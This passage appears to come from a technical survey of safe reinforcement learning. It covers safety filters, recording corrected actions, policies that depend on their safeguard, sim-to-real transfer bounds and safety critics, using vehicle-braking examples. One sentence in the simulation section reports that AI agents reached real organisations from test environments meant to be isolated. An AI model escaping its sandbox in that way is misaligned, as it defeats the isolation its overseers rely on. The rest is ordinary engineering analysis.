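A safeguard that prevents accidents also limits which situations the agent can record. Suppose the vehicle approaches the wall at 10 m/s and the fallback takes over 14.5 m away, as it must if the brakes can be relied on for only 4 m/s². The learner then never controls the vehicle closer than 14.5 m at that speed. The vehicle travels another 2 m before the brakes act, so the data contain no state at 10 m/s closer than 12.5 m. On a dry road, contact becomes unavoidable at 10 m. The data therefore lack the states around this distance that separate a near miss from a collision, and a safety model has to extrapolate where its accuracy matters most.

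Statisticians call data censored when observation ends before the outcome is known, for example because a patient leaves a drug trial early. A takeover similarly hides what the rejected action would have done, but the run still records an outcome, and a good one. If a safety model trains on proposed actions and records only whether contact followed, "keep speed at 14.5 m" is labelled "no contact" every time, because the fallback braked. The model learns how safe the proposal is with the fallback present, and more runs make that estimate more confident without correcting it. Real-DRL makes better use of these data by giving extra weight to recoveries near the edge, but it cannot supply examples from beyond the edge.

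### Early corrections hide more

A filter that corrects gently can keep more situations out of the data than a fallback that acts late. At 10 m/s, the barrier-function filter in the previous section makes the vehicle brake from 30 m with α = 0.5 but only from 15 m with α = 2, so the full-speed data omit twice as much of the approach with α = 0.5.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) provides some experimental support for this. The team trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations. The agents had to balance a simulated pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The safeguards were Simplex fallbacks, which switch to a backup controller at the last moment, and barrier-function filters. Each had an explicit version, with a safe set defined in advance, and an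 implicit version, which simulated the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the system safe.

In the docking tasks, agents trained with the filters generally started to succeed earlier, but those trained with a Simplex fallback reached higher rewards. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the more varied data that agents collect when the safeguard intervenes later. This is plausible, but the reward curves alone cannot confirm it.

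Corrections also change how often the learner tries each safe action. Suppose its proposals are spread evenly between braking at 5 m/s² and accelerating at 5 m/s², and the vehicle must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. Three quarters of the proposals are then unsafe. A filter that picks the nearest safe action replaces them all with braking at 2.5 m/s². A fallback replaces them all with full braking, while a safeguard that picks a safe action at random spreads them evenly over the safe range.

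Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe these distortions in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They also report that replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one often leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost no safe actions. For the vehicle, repeatedly applying the mildest permitted braking eventually leaves full braking as the only safe action.

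### Which action to record

A correction replaces the action the learner proposed with another, which the machine carries out. The reward and the next state always come from the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to store the step: the proposed action alone, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, and both the penalised proposal and the executed action as separate examples.

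A run with two decisions shows the difference. A vehicle travels toward a wall at 10 m/s. At 25 m from the wall, and again at 15 m, the learner chooses between keeping its speed for a second, which earns a reward of 1, and braking, which earns 0. At 25 m it keeps its speed, which is safe. At 15 m it proposes to keep its speed again, but the filter brakes, and the vehicle stops 5 m from the wall. The table shows what the learner can infer about the second decision. Where a penalty applies, it is 0.5.

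| Stored for the second decision | Value of "keep speed" | Value of "brake" | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0 | Unknown until proposed, then 0 | No reason to prefer braking |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.5 | Unknown until proposed, then 0 | Prefers braking once it has tried it |
| Executed action | Unknown | 0 | Depends on how the network extrapolates |
| Both, with penalty | −0.5 | 0 | Prefers braking immediately |

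The third option accurately records what the machine did but omits the mistake. Keeping speed earned 1 at 25 m, so a network may extrapolate that value to 15 m and continue to propose keeping speed there. The filter will correct the proposal each time, and each correction will add another example of braking to the data.

The penalty can also be too large. If it is 4 and the policy still proposes to keep its speed at 15 m half the time, the average penalty at 15 m is 2. Keeping speed at 25 m then has a value of 1 − 2 = −1, so the learner will learn to brake there, 10 m earlier than necessary.

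Krasowski and colleagues compared the four options on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds for each. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the safeguard replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones or with the nearest safe one. This option also did better than the average of the same algorithms without a safeguard. Storing the executed action helped when the safeguard chose the nearest safe action but made learning worse when it chose a random one.

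The likely reason is that a random replacement can be very different from anything the policy would choose. This matters most for on-policy algorithms, which assume that their data come from the current policy, and the problem was clear with one of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing executed actions only when using off-policy algorithms. They also warn that an agent might exploit a badly designed penalty. Their task was simple, and because the safeguards stayed on, the comparison does not show how the policies would perform without them.

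With a constant penalty, the learner can detect that a proposal was wrong, but not by how much. If the vehicle must brake at 2.5 m/s², proposals to brake at 2.4 m/s² and to accelerate at 3 m/s² lead to the same action and the same penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of information action aliasing. A penalty proportional to the filter's correction restores the difference. At 0.1 per m/s², the penalties are 0.01 for the first proposal and 0.55 for the second, so the learner can work out which way to change its proposals. Earlier studies cited in the paper, including one on real quadrotors, found that proportional penalties often work better than constant ones or none.

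The problem is worse when engineers build the filter into the policy and train through it. A small change to an unsafe proposal may leave the executed action the same, so training receives no signal in that direction. If they instead treat the filter as part of the environment, a separate network estimates the value of each proposal, and that estimate can still provide some signal. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when the filter was built into the policy, but with a suitable penalty that approach matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

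### Policies that depend on their safeguard

Hamilton and colleagues trained policies with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, then tested each finished policy 100 times with its safeguard on and 100 times with it off. The table shows how often PPO agents with a Simplex fallback docked successfully in two dimensions.

| Version of the fallback | What the agent stored | Success with fallback | Success without |
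|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Proposed action | 92% | 34% |
| Implicit | Proposed action with penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Explicit | Proposed action | 85% | 83% |
| Explicit | Proposed action with penalty | 88% | 89% |
| Explicit | Executed action | 0% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on a safeguard, and that training with one always carries this risk. This dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, less likely with a penalty, and partly due to the random seed. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty and the implicit fallback succeeded in 89% of tests with the fallback active and 92% without it.

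The success rates understate the problem because they don't show whether the spacecraft obeyed its speed limit, which fell as it approached its target. Without the explicit fallback, agents trained without a penalty still docked in 83% of tests, but they broke the speed limit in about two thirds of all time steps. When the fallback was on, it had corrected them about equally often. Agents trained with a penalty broke the limit in about 0.2% of steps.

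The agents that stored executed actions did even worse. The fallback intervened in almost every time step, and none of them docked. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way stayed within the permitted angle for all 200 steps with the fallback, but for only 65 on average without it. SAC agents trained the same way hardly needed the fallback. These results support the advice to avoid storing executed actions with on-policy algorithms.

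The comparison of PPO and SAC is less informative for docking. SAC agents trained with the explicit fallback succeeded in less than 6% of two-dimensional tests, regardless of what they stored, and the designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. The team also did not vary the size of the penalty. Across all the experiments, agents that trained with no safeguard and received a penalty for each violation produced the most consistent results. Training this way is possible in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean accepting the violations. When exploration has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a safeguard with a penalty for each intervention.

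### When the filter is part of the environment

A learner's dependence on a safeguard is harmless if the safeguard is never removed. Oh and colleagues take this view and treat the filter as part of the learner's environment. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the filter carries out the action φ(s, a). The learner stores a, but φ(s, a) determines the reward and the next state. The learner therefore faces an ordinary learning task in which no proposal can cause a failure.

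The theorem requires a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The actions that reach the machine are then exactly the safe ones, so for any estimate V of the value of the next state s′,

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

The left side is the best value a policy can achieve behind the filter, and the right side is the best value for a policy that must always be safe. The two sides are equal in every state, so both problems have the same solution. A policy within ε of the best result behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy, so a perfect filter does not reduce the performance a safe policy can reach in the long run.

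Like the guarantee of safe training, this result assumes a safe start and unchanging dynamics. It also assumes that the rewards don't change, that a perfect filter exists, stays the same during training and remains in place afterwards, and that the learning algorithm explores enough to converge. The theorem does not establish how long convergence takes.

The experiments used Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The filter that simulated each proposed action in advance prevented all violations in training, but it had the advantage that a stopped car is known to be safe. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, though fewer than either method without a filter. Agents trained with either filter finished with rewards at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. When the task was to circle a track, the simulating filter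 also sped up learning, probably because the agent spent less time on paths that ended at the wall.

These results are compatible with the findings of Hamilton and colleagues because the theorem covers the policy and filter together, while the tests with the safeguard off measured the policy alone. In the example with two decisions, storing the proposal without a penalty gives "keep speed" and "brake" the same value at 15 m, and they are equally good when the filter is on. A policy that always proposes to keep its speed is therefore optimal under the theorem, but without the filter the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m/s.

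A penalty can bring the two closer. With a perfect filter, a penalty p for each correction does not lower the best possible result, because the policy can always propose the safe action itself. A policy that comes within ε of that result needs at most ε/p corrections per run on average, with later corrections discounted like later rewards. For ε = 0.5 and p = 1, the policy may still need one correction every two runs, and each of those could be a crash without the filter. This helps explain why penalties reduce dependence on the filter but don't reliably remove it.

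The theorem also does not cover filters that are too strict, such as one that takes over at 22 m on every road. With this filter, even the best policy has to brake that early on a dry road, and more training cannot change this. Krasowski and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an automated vehicle stands at the side of the road forever.

The assumption that the filter stays the same conflicts with the plan to widen it as data arrive. Suppose the limit moves from 22 m to 12 m after engineers measure the brakes. In the old records, proposing to keep speed at 18 m results in braking, but under the new filter the vehicle keeps its speed. Records of executed actions remain correct. It is therefore sensible to log the proposed action, the executed action and the filter version, so that engineers can rebuild the training data after each change.

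### Learning to cooperate with the filter

In September 2026, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested whether a filter has to be present during training or can be added later (*Turning Safety into Competence*). Two four-legged robots each tried to be the first to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 m field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In a second version of the game, one robot attacked and the other defended.

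Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy behind that filter and keeps the same filter during use. The policy isn't penalized for corrections, but their effects are part of its training, so it can learn tactics that avoid unnecessary ones. The researchers compared S2C with four methods trained without a filter, adding the S2C filter to those four for the matches. The table shows two of the four. One ended each training run at the first violation, and the other used an adaptive penalty to keep violations within a set limit.

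| Training method | Filter during play | Wins, equal roles | Games without own violation, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Games without own violation, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Run ends at a violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Run ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
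| Adaptive penalty | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the game with equal roles, adding the filter after training made all four methods safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the attack-and-defence game, the filter lowered the win rate of the method that ended runs at a violation by 22 points and made it no safer, although this method's results varied widely between training runs. According to Wu and colleagues, policies trained without the filter repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, and the filter's constant corrections disrupt their play.

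This is strong evidence for training with the filter that will be used later, at least in this game. On a real robot playing against a person, S2C achieved its goal in 7 of 10 trials as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender, more than any of the four other methods in either role. It broke a safety rule in two trials as attacker and one as defender.

A policy that learns to cooperate with a filter also depends on it. None of the comparisons tested an S2C policy without its filter, so its safety without one is unknown. Even with the filter, the robot broke a rule in 10 to 12% of simulated games. Wu and colleagues extend the theorem about perfect filters to competitive games, but their learned filter is approximate, and they have no guarantee for its remaining errors.

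## When exploring in simulation is enough

Filters and fallbacks keep a learner out of the states closest to failure, so its training data don't include those states. A simulator can supply data from them without damaging a vehicle, but a simulated vehicle never behaves exactly like a real one. This difference is called the simulation gap.

Exploring in simulation can replace dangerous exploration in reality if four conditions hold:

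- The simulator models every effect that decides safety, and engineers know how large its errors are. For the vehicle, these effects are the deceleration b and the delay before the brakes act. If the vehicle relies on a camera, they also include the wall's appearance.
- The conditions that the real system will meet lie inside the simulated range.
- Engineers have checked the simulator's predictions against real trials near the limits of safety. These trials can sometimes be harmless. Braking towards a painted line on an empty track, for example, gives the same stopping distance as braking towards a wall.
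- Nothing the agent does in the simulator can affect the real system. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached real organisations from test environments meant to be isolated.

Suppose a simulator assumes a braking deceleration of b = 5 m/s², and the vehicle learns to start braking 10 m from the wall when travelling at 10 m/s. If the real brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at about 7.1 m/s. More simulated runs would not have revealed the problem, because the simulated vehicle always stops in time.

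### How a small error grows

The simulation lemma limits how much a simulator's errors can matter. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a known reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest difference, for any state and action, between the real and simulated probabilities of any set of next states. If V is the expected total reward of a policy π, then

|V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ ε · H(H − 1)/2

At each step, the real and simulated runs have a chance of at most ε of diverging. Once they diverge, their rewards can differ by up to 1 at every remaining step. Adding this up gives the quadratic growth, as it did for the errors of a cloned policy.

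A policy that is optimal in the simulator can do worse in reality than the best policy by up to twice this amount, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the first and underestimate the value of the second. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly looser limit of 2H²ε on this loss.

The bound becomes useless for long tasks. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, it keeps adding new errors even when the two runs have already parted. They instead track the probability that the runs are still together, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. This gives a limit of

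H − (1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε

The table compares the two limits for ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Highest possible reward | Original limit on the error | Limit of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 |

The original limit for 10,000 steps is five times the highest possible reward. The new limit never exceeds that reward, but it is still large, and Lobel and Parr prove that no tighter limit is possible under their assumptions. In their example, one system stays in a good state forever, while the other has a small chance at each step of moving permanently into a bad state. At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

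By the same reasoning, the real and simulated probabilities of failure can differ by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With ε = 0.001, a policy that never fails in the simulator could fail in up to 9.5% of real runs of 100 steps, and in up to 63% of runs of 1,000 steps.

The lemma's bound can also be far too loose for physical machines. If the simulated brakes always deliver exactly 5.00 m/s² and the real ones 4.99, the next states never match exactly, so ε is 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing, even though the real vehicle needs only 2 cm more to stop. Bounds based on the distance between states handle this better, but they need a Lipschitz constant, which is as hard to determine here as in safe Bayesian optimisation.

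Many simulators are models fitted to recorded data, and their worst error over all states and actions is unknown. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for this case, in which the limit depends on the model's average error in the recorded situations and on how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the recordings. A simulator fitted to recordings of careful drivers may therefore predict their stops accurately and still be unreliable for a vehicle that brakes late.

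### Training on a range of conditions

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from run to run, so the policy has to work under all of them. If b varies between 2 and 6 m/s² and the vehicle cannot tell which value applies, it has to start braking 25 m from the wall to be safe in every run. This also keeps it safe when b is 2.5. But on a dry road, where b is 5, it stops 15 m short of the wall and has to creep the rest of the way.

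The vehicle learns to brake at 25 m only if the penalty for a crash is high enough, because training normally maximises the average reward. Suppose every value of b between 2 and 6 is equally likely, each metre of early braking costs 1, and a crash costs C. Braking at a distance x between 8.3 and 25 m then has an expected cost of

x + C · (50/x − 2)/4

With C = 50, the best braking point is 25 m. With C = 20, it is 15.8 m, and the vehicle hits the wall in 29% of runs. A randomised simulator can therefore include the dangerous conditions and still produce a policy that often crashes in them.

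In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained four reinforcement-learning controllers with domain randomisation to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The results illustrate the difference between average and worst-case performance. All four controllers reached similar rewards, but the share of test scenarios in which they broke a safety limit ranged from 2.6% to 13.7%.

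The choice of range matters too. If b falls to 1.5 m/s² on ice, a vehicle that brakes at 25 m still hits the wall at 5 m/s. Widening the range helps only up to a point, and Curcio and colleagues warn that very broad randomisation can add scenarios that no policy can solve. With b = 0.5 m/s², the vehicle would need 100 m to stop, so it would crash in every run that starts 50 m from the wall and learn little from them.

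### Measuring the machine

Engineers can also measure the real machine and correct the simulator. If they find that b is 5 m/s² with an error of at most 0.2 m/s², the vehicle can brake at 10.4 m instead of 25 m. Braking later is much faster, but the result applies only to roads like the one they measured.

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is an influential example of exploring in simulation. The motors of the four-legged robot ANYmal had springs, friction and delays that were hard to describe with equations. The team moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes and recorded how its 12 motors responded. They then trained a small neural network to predict each motor's force from its recent movements, and added this network to an ordinary physics simulator. Policies trained in this simulator worked on the real robot, which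 ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record, and could get up after a fall. Policies trained with simpler motor models failed on the real robot.

The method succeeded because the team had identified the effect that mattered and could measure it safely. As well as correcting the simulator for this effect, they randomised the robot's simulated masses and dimensions. It is sensible to measure the largest source of error and randomise what remains uncertain.

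### Learning how to explore from an inaccurate simulator

A simulator can be too inaccurate to produce a good policy but still help an agent collect useful data. Wagenmaker and colleagues observe that collecting informative data about a task often requires less precision than solving it. A robot that cannot yet push an object to its target can still learn how to reach the object and move it.

They illustrate this with a task of H steps in which the agent chooses between two actions. To find the best policy, it must reach a particular state near the end, which requires choosing the first action every time. With 20 steps, an agent that chooses at random does this in about one run in 500,000. The simulator is wrong about where that state leads, so the optimal policy in the simulator chooses the second action. Transferring that policy to the real system gives no useful information. But the simulator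 is accurate up to that point, so the agent can use it to learn a set of policies that reach every state, including that one. When it runs these policies on the real system, it soon discovers where the state leads.

The general method trains a varied set of exploration policies in the simulator. In the real system, the agent follows one of them for some number of steps and then acts at random. It uses all the resulting data to estimate the best policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this method can reach any desired accuracy with a number of real runs that grows polynomially with H, whereas for some tasks, transferring the simulator's best policy and adding random actions takes exponentially many runs.

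The theorem has several conditions. The simulator and the real system must have the same states, actions, rewards and starting state. A list of d features must be enough to describe how each system moves from state to state, and some policy in the simulator must be able to explore every combination of those features. The learner's set of candidate value functions has to be rich enough. Finally, the simulator's error must satisfy

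ε ≤ λ/(64 · d · H · A³)

where A is the number of actions and λ measures how easily policies can explore the features in the simulator. The limit does not depend on how good the final policy has to be, so a fixed simulator error no longer limits the result. But it is extremely strict. With d = 10, H = 20, A = 3 and λ = 0.1, ε has to be below about 0.0000003. The required number of runs also grows with H¹⁶. The theorem shows that the approach can work in principle, but an engineer could hardly use it to approve a simulator.

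The robot results are more encouraging. A Franka robot arm had to push a 75 mm puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. The team trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps, varying the friction and adding noise to the observations. They also trained a policy in the simulator to do the task itself. This policy failed on the real arm, and it still failed after further training there in all six runs. When the exploration policies collected the data, the arm learned the task in all six runs. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single simple task.

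In a simulated hammering task, the nail's position and stiffness lay well outside the range used in training. Exploration policies again led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than direct transfer. This suggests the approach can sometimes help when the second condition for relying on simulation fails.

However, it moves part of the exploration back into the real world. The proof requires random actions, and the method has no safety constraint. A puck can go in the wrong direction without harm, but a vehicle that drives towards the wall and then acts at random would need a filter or a fallback, which would again limit the data it could record.

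### Measuring how well a simulator predicts

A common way to test a simulator is to run several policies both in simulation and in reality and calculate the correlation between the results. A high correlation means the simulator can help choose between policies, but the chosen policy may still be unsafe.

Suppose three policies start braking 12, 16 and 20 m from a wall. A simulator with b = 5 predicts that they will stop 2, 6 and 10 m from the wall. If the real b is 2.5, the vehicle needs 20 m to stop, so the real margins are −8, −4 and 0 m. The predicted and real margins have a correlation of 1 and the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but the first two hit the wall and the third stops just as it reaches it.

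Pairing individual trials makes it possible to correct such errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim, which combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. The team recreates each real trial in the simulator to measure its average error, then uses that error to correct the results of additional simulated trials. In its simplest form, the estimate is

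average result of the additional simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

For example, a robot might succeed in 70% of the real trials, in 60% of their simulated copies and in 58% of the additional simulated trials. SureSim adds the 10-point difference between the real trials and their copies to the 58%, which gives an estimate of 68%. It also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for small samples, no matter how poor the simulator is.

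The team tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up and placed objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials in each case.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three positions | −0.05 | None |

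The last two rows are for the same policy and simulator. Leaving out one difficult starting position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict. A simulator's usefulness therefore depends on the question, so a single validity score for the whole simulator would be misleading.

Simulated trials help only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results. When real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. Adding ever more simulated trials does not help much, because the 60 paired trials limit how precisely the team can estimate the correction. In the first case, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16.0 percentage points.

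This gain is modest but trustworthy. However, SureSim estimates average performance, which is a poor measure of the risk of rare accidents. If all 60 real trials are free of accidents, the true accident rate could still be about 5%. If the simulator leaves out the cause of an accident, the additional simulated trials cannot reveal it.

### Statistical verification before transfer

Curcio and colleagues look for rare failures more directly, by testing a policy on random simulated scenarios until they either find a failure or have enough evidence that failures are rare. Their method works as follows:

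1. Use a simple model of the machine to calculate a small region of starting states that a basic controller can handle.
2. Train a neural network on a set of scenarios from that region.
3. Test it on new random scenarios. If it breaks a safety limit or performs too poorly, add the failed scenarios to the training set and train it again.
4. Once it passes, enlarge the region in one direction and repeat. If training fails there, return to the last verified policy and try another direction.

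A policy passes when the team has 99% confidence that it would fail in at most 1% of scenarios. With a fixed number of tests, this takes 459 runs without a failure, which is easy in simulation but slow on a real machine. The final verified region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for the cart and pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor.

The team then tried the verified policies on real machines. A version trained with noise in its observations and actions performed best overall. With a powerful fan blowing at the quadrotor, both learned policies completed the course, but the basic controller failed.

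The guarantee covers only scenarios drawn from the simulator. If the simulator has an error of ε = 0.001 per step, a failure rate of 1% in simulation could become 10.5% over 100 real steps. First-stage policies had passed verification in the initial region, but the one trained without noise failed to balance the pole in a later test. Both first-stage quadrotor policies failed in a more detailed simulator, and one of them crashed. Passing the test in one simulator is therefore weak evidence about performance in another, let alone in reality. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a large verified region to transfer well, and they leave a firmer link between simulated and real guarantees to future work.

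### Simulators that generate video

Physics simulators need a model of every object, and building realistic scenes can take months. Some recent simulators instead use video models, which generate the images that a robot's cameras would record after each action. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind further trained the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it could predict the views from four cameras for a given sequence of movements.

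The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran over 1,600 real trials in total. The simulator ranked the policies well but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. In another test, the team changed the background, added toys as distractions or replaced the object the robot had to move. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would lower the success rate the most, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

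They also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. An image editor added hazards to pictures of ordinary scenes, and the video model predicted what the policy would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still lying on it. The team then built both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way, so in these two cases the simulator had revealed real faults without putting anyone at risk.

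Waymo introduced a similar tool for its self-driving cars in February 2026. The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and produces both camera images and laser distance measurements (lidar). Engineers can change the weather or add other road users with a written instruction. They can also alter the car's route in a recorded drive to see what would have happened. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by then, so they would have encountered an event that occurs once in 100 million miles only about twice.

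A generated rare event can show that a policy has a fault, especially if engineers can safely reproduce the fault in reality. It can also provide training examples and help compare two versions of the software. But if the car avoids a generated elephant, this shows only that its software reacted well to those images and simulated movements. A real elephant might behave differently. A simulator also cannot determine how often such encounters happen, which engineers need to know to calculate the overall risk.

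Physical effects that are hard to see are a particular problem. A video model can show convincing snow on a road but have the car brake as if the road were dry. Wang and colleagues warn that visual realism can hide physical errors. They also note that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, whereas a learned simulator's validity depends on its data. Videos of ordinary driving rarely show a car 8 m from a wall at 10 m/s, so a video model has few examples of the situation where its prediction matters most.

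The Veo simulator had clear faults of this kind. Contact with small objects was difficult to simulate, and in one case an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Its episodes lasted only eight seconds. In the ordinary tests, the scenes resembled the data used to train both the policy and the simulator, so both could be unreliable in the same situations. Waymo's announcement gives no figures comparing generated scenes with real ones. Such simulators are already useful for finding faults, but a long series of generated events without an accident is therefore much weaker evidence of safety.

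### What regulators accept

The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes shows how a regulator can accept simulation for a specific purpose. The Universities of Virginia and Padua developed it to test the control software of an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts an insulin pump. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of such software, so researchers could go straight from simulation to clinical trials.

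The simulator contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (*In Silico Preclinical Trials*, 2009) checked it by comparing the virtual patients' responses to insulin with the range found in real patients. They also compared simulated blood sugar with measurements from children in clinical studies, and from adults whose blood sugar researchers had deliberately lowered under supervision. The comparison with adults tested the simulator close to the most important danger, because too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause unconsciousness or death.

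However, the acceptance covered only the testing of insulin control before human trials, and the developers stressed that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. Simulation could rule out poor algorithms and test others in extreme situations, but clinical trials still had to follow. Later research showed that insulin's effect increases non-linearly when blood sugar is very low, which meant that the simulator, though carefully validated, had been least accurate near the limit of safety. The developers revised it in 2013 to include this effect.

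Rules on automated driving also require evidence for each use of simulation. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation for scenarios that are difficult to create on a test track or public road, but the manufacturer must show that the simulator is valid for that scenario and that its results agree with physical tests. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to show that all the simulation tools they rely on are credible. They have to show what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what expertise their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle's intended operating conditions. They must also examine which inputs affect the results most and how uncertain those inputs are.

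These rules largely overlap with the first three conditions for relying on simulation. They can't supply the missing measurements, which is a serious problem when the scenario includes other people.

### Why people are hard to simulate

People react to what a vehicle does, so a simulator cannot just replay their recorded movements. If the simulated vehicle brakes where the recorded one kept going, the replayed car behind will drive into it, even though a real driver might have stopped. The simulator therefore needs a model of how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond, but the data do not directly show their intentions or attention.

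Small errors in such a model can determine whether a collision occurs. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully from 10 m/s and a car with equally good brakes follows 12 m behind at the same speed. If the simulated driver always reacts within a second, the car travels at most 10 m before braking and stops at least 2 m short of the vehicle. A real driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 15 m before braking and hits the vehicle.

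Engineers can vary drivers' reaction time in the simulator, but they need to know how often real drivers react late, and why. They cannot check this in near-collisions by asking people to step in front of moving vehicles. A dummy on a moving platform can match a pedestrian's shape and speed, but it does not hesitate, wave the driver on or turn back.

People also change their behaviour as they get used to new technology. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always give way may cross in front of them more often, and a simulator based on older recordings would not predict this.

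## Training a model of danger from few dangerous examples

Close calls are rare in ordinary operation, safeguards prevent many that would otherwise happen, and a simulator may reproduce the important ones inaccurately. A safety model therefore has to learn from few dangerous examples or none. The most common kind of safety model is the safety critic introduced at the start, which estimates the chance of future failure after each action.

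### How one collision labels the steps before it

For each recorded step, training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimate Q and a target. The target is 1 if the state is a failure, and otherwise γ times the critic's estimate for the next step. A failure therefore affects the estimates for the steps before it in the recording.

Suppose the vehicle drives at a steady 10 m/s and makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, at 12 m, 8 m and 4 m from the wall, before it hits the wall. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.8, and each pass through the data uses the estimates from the previous pass.

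| Pass | Keep speed at 12 m | Keep speed at 8 m | Keep speed at 4 m | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

The value at 12 m is the useful one because the vehicle can still stop there. If the vehicle brakes at 12 m in another run and stops 2 m from the wall, the value of braking there stays at 0, so the critic can assign the two actions different values.

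The critic's values also depend on the policy in control. At 16 m, keeping speed leads to 12 m. If the policy then brakes half the time, the value of keeping speed at 16 m is 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0), or about 0.2. Once the policy always brakes at 12 m, the correct value is 0. Old estimates therefore become wrong as the policy improves or gets worse.

### Collecting violations on purpose

To address the shortage of failures, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, deliberately caused failures under controlled conditions before the agent started to learn its task. In the navigation tasks and on a real robot, they started the agent at random places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In two simulated tasks where a gripper had to lift a block without toppling others, they added noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks.

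| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation, first version | 8,000 | 455 |
| Simple navigation, second version | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 |
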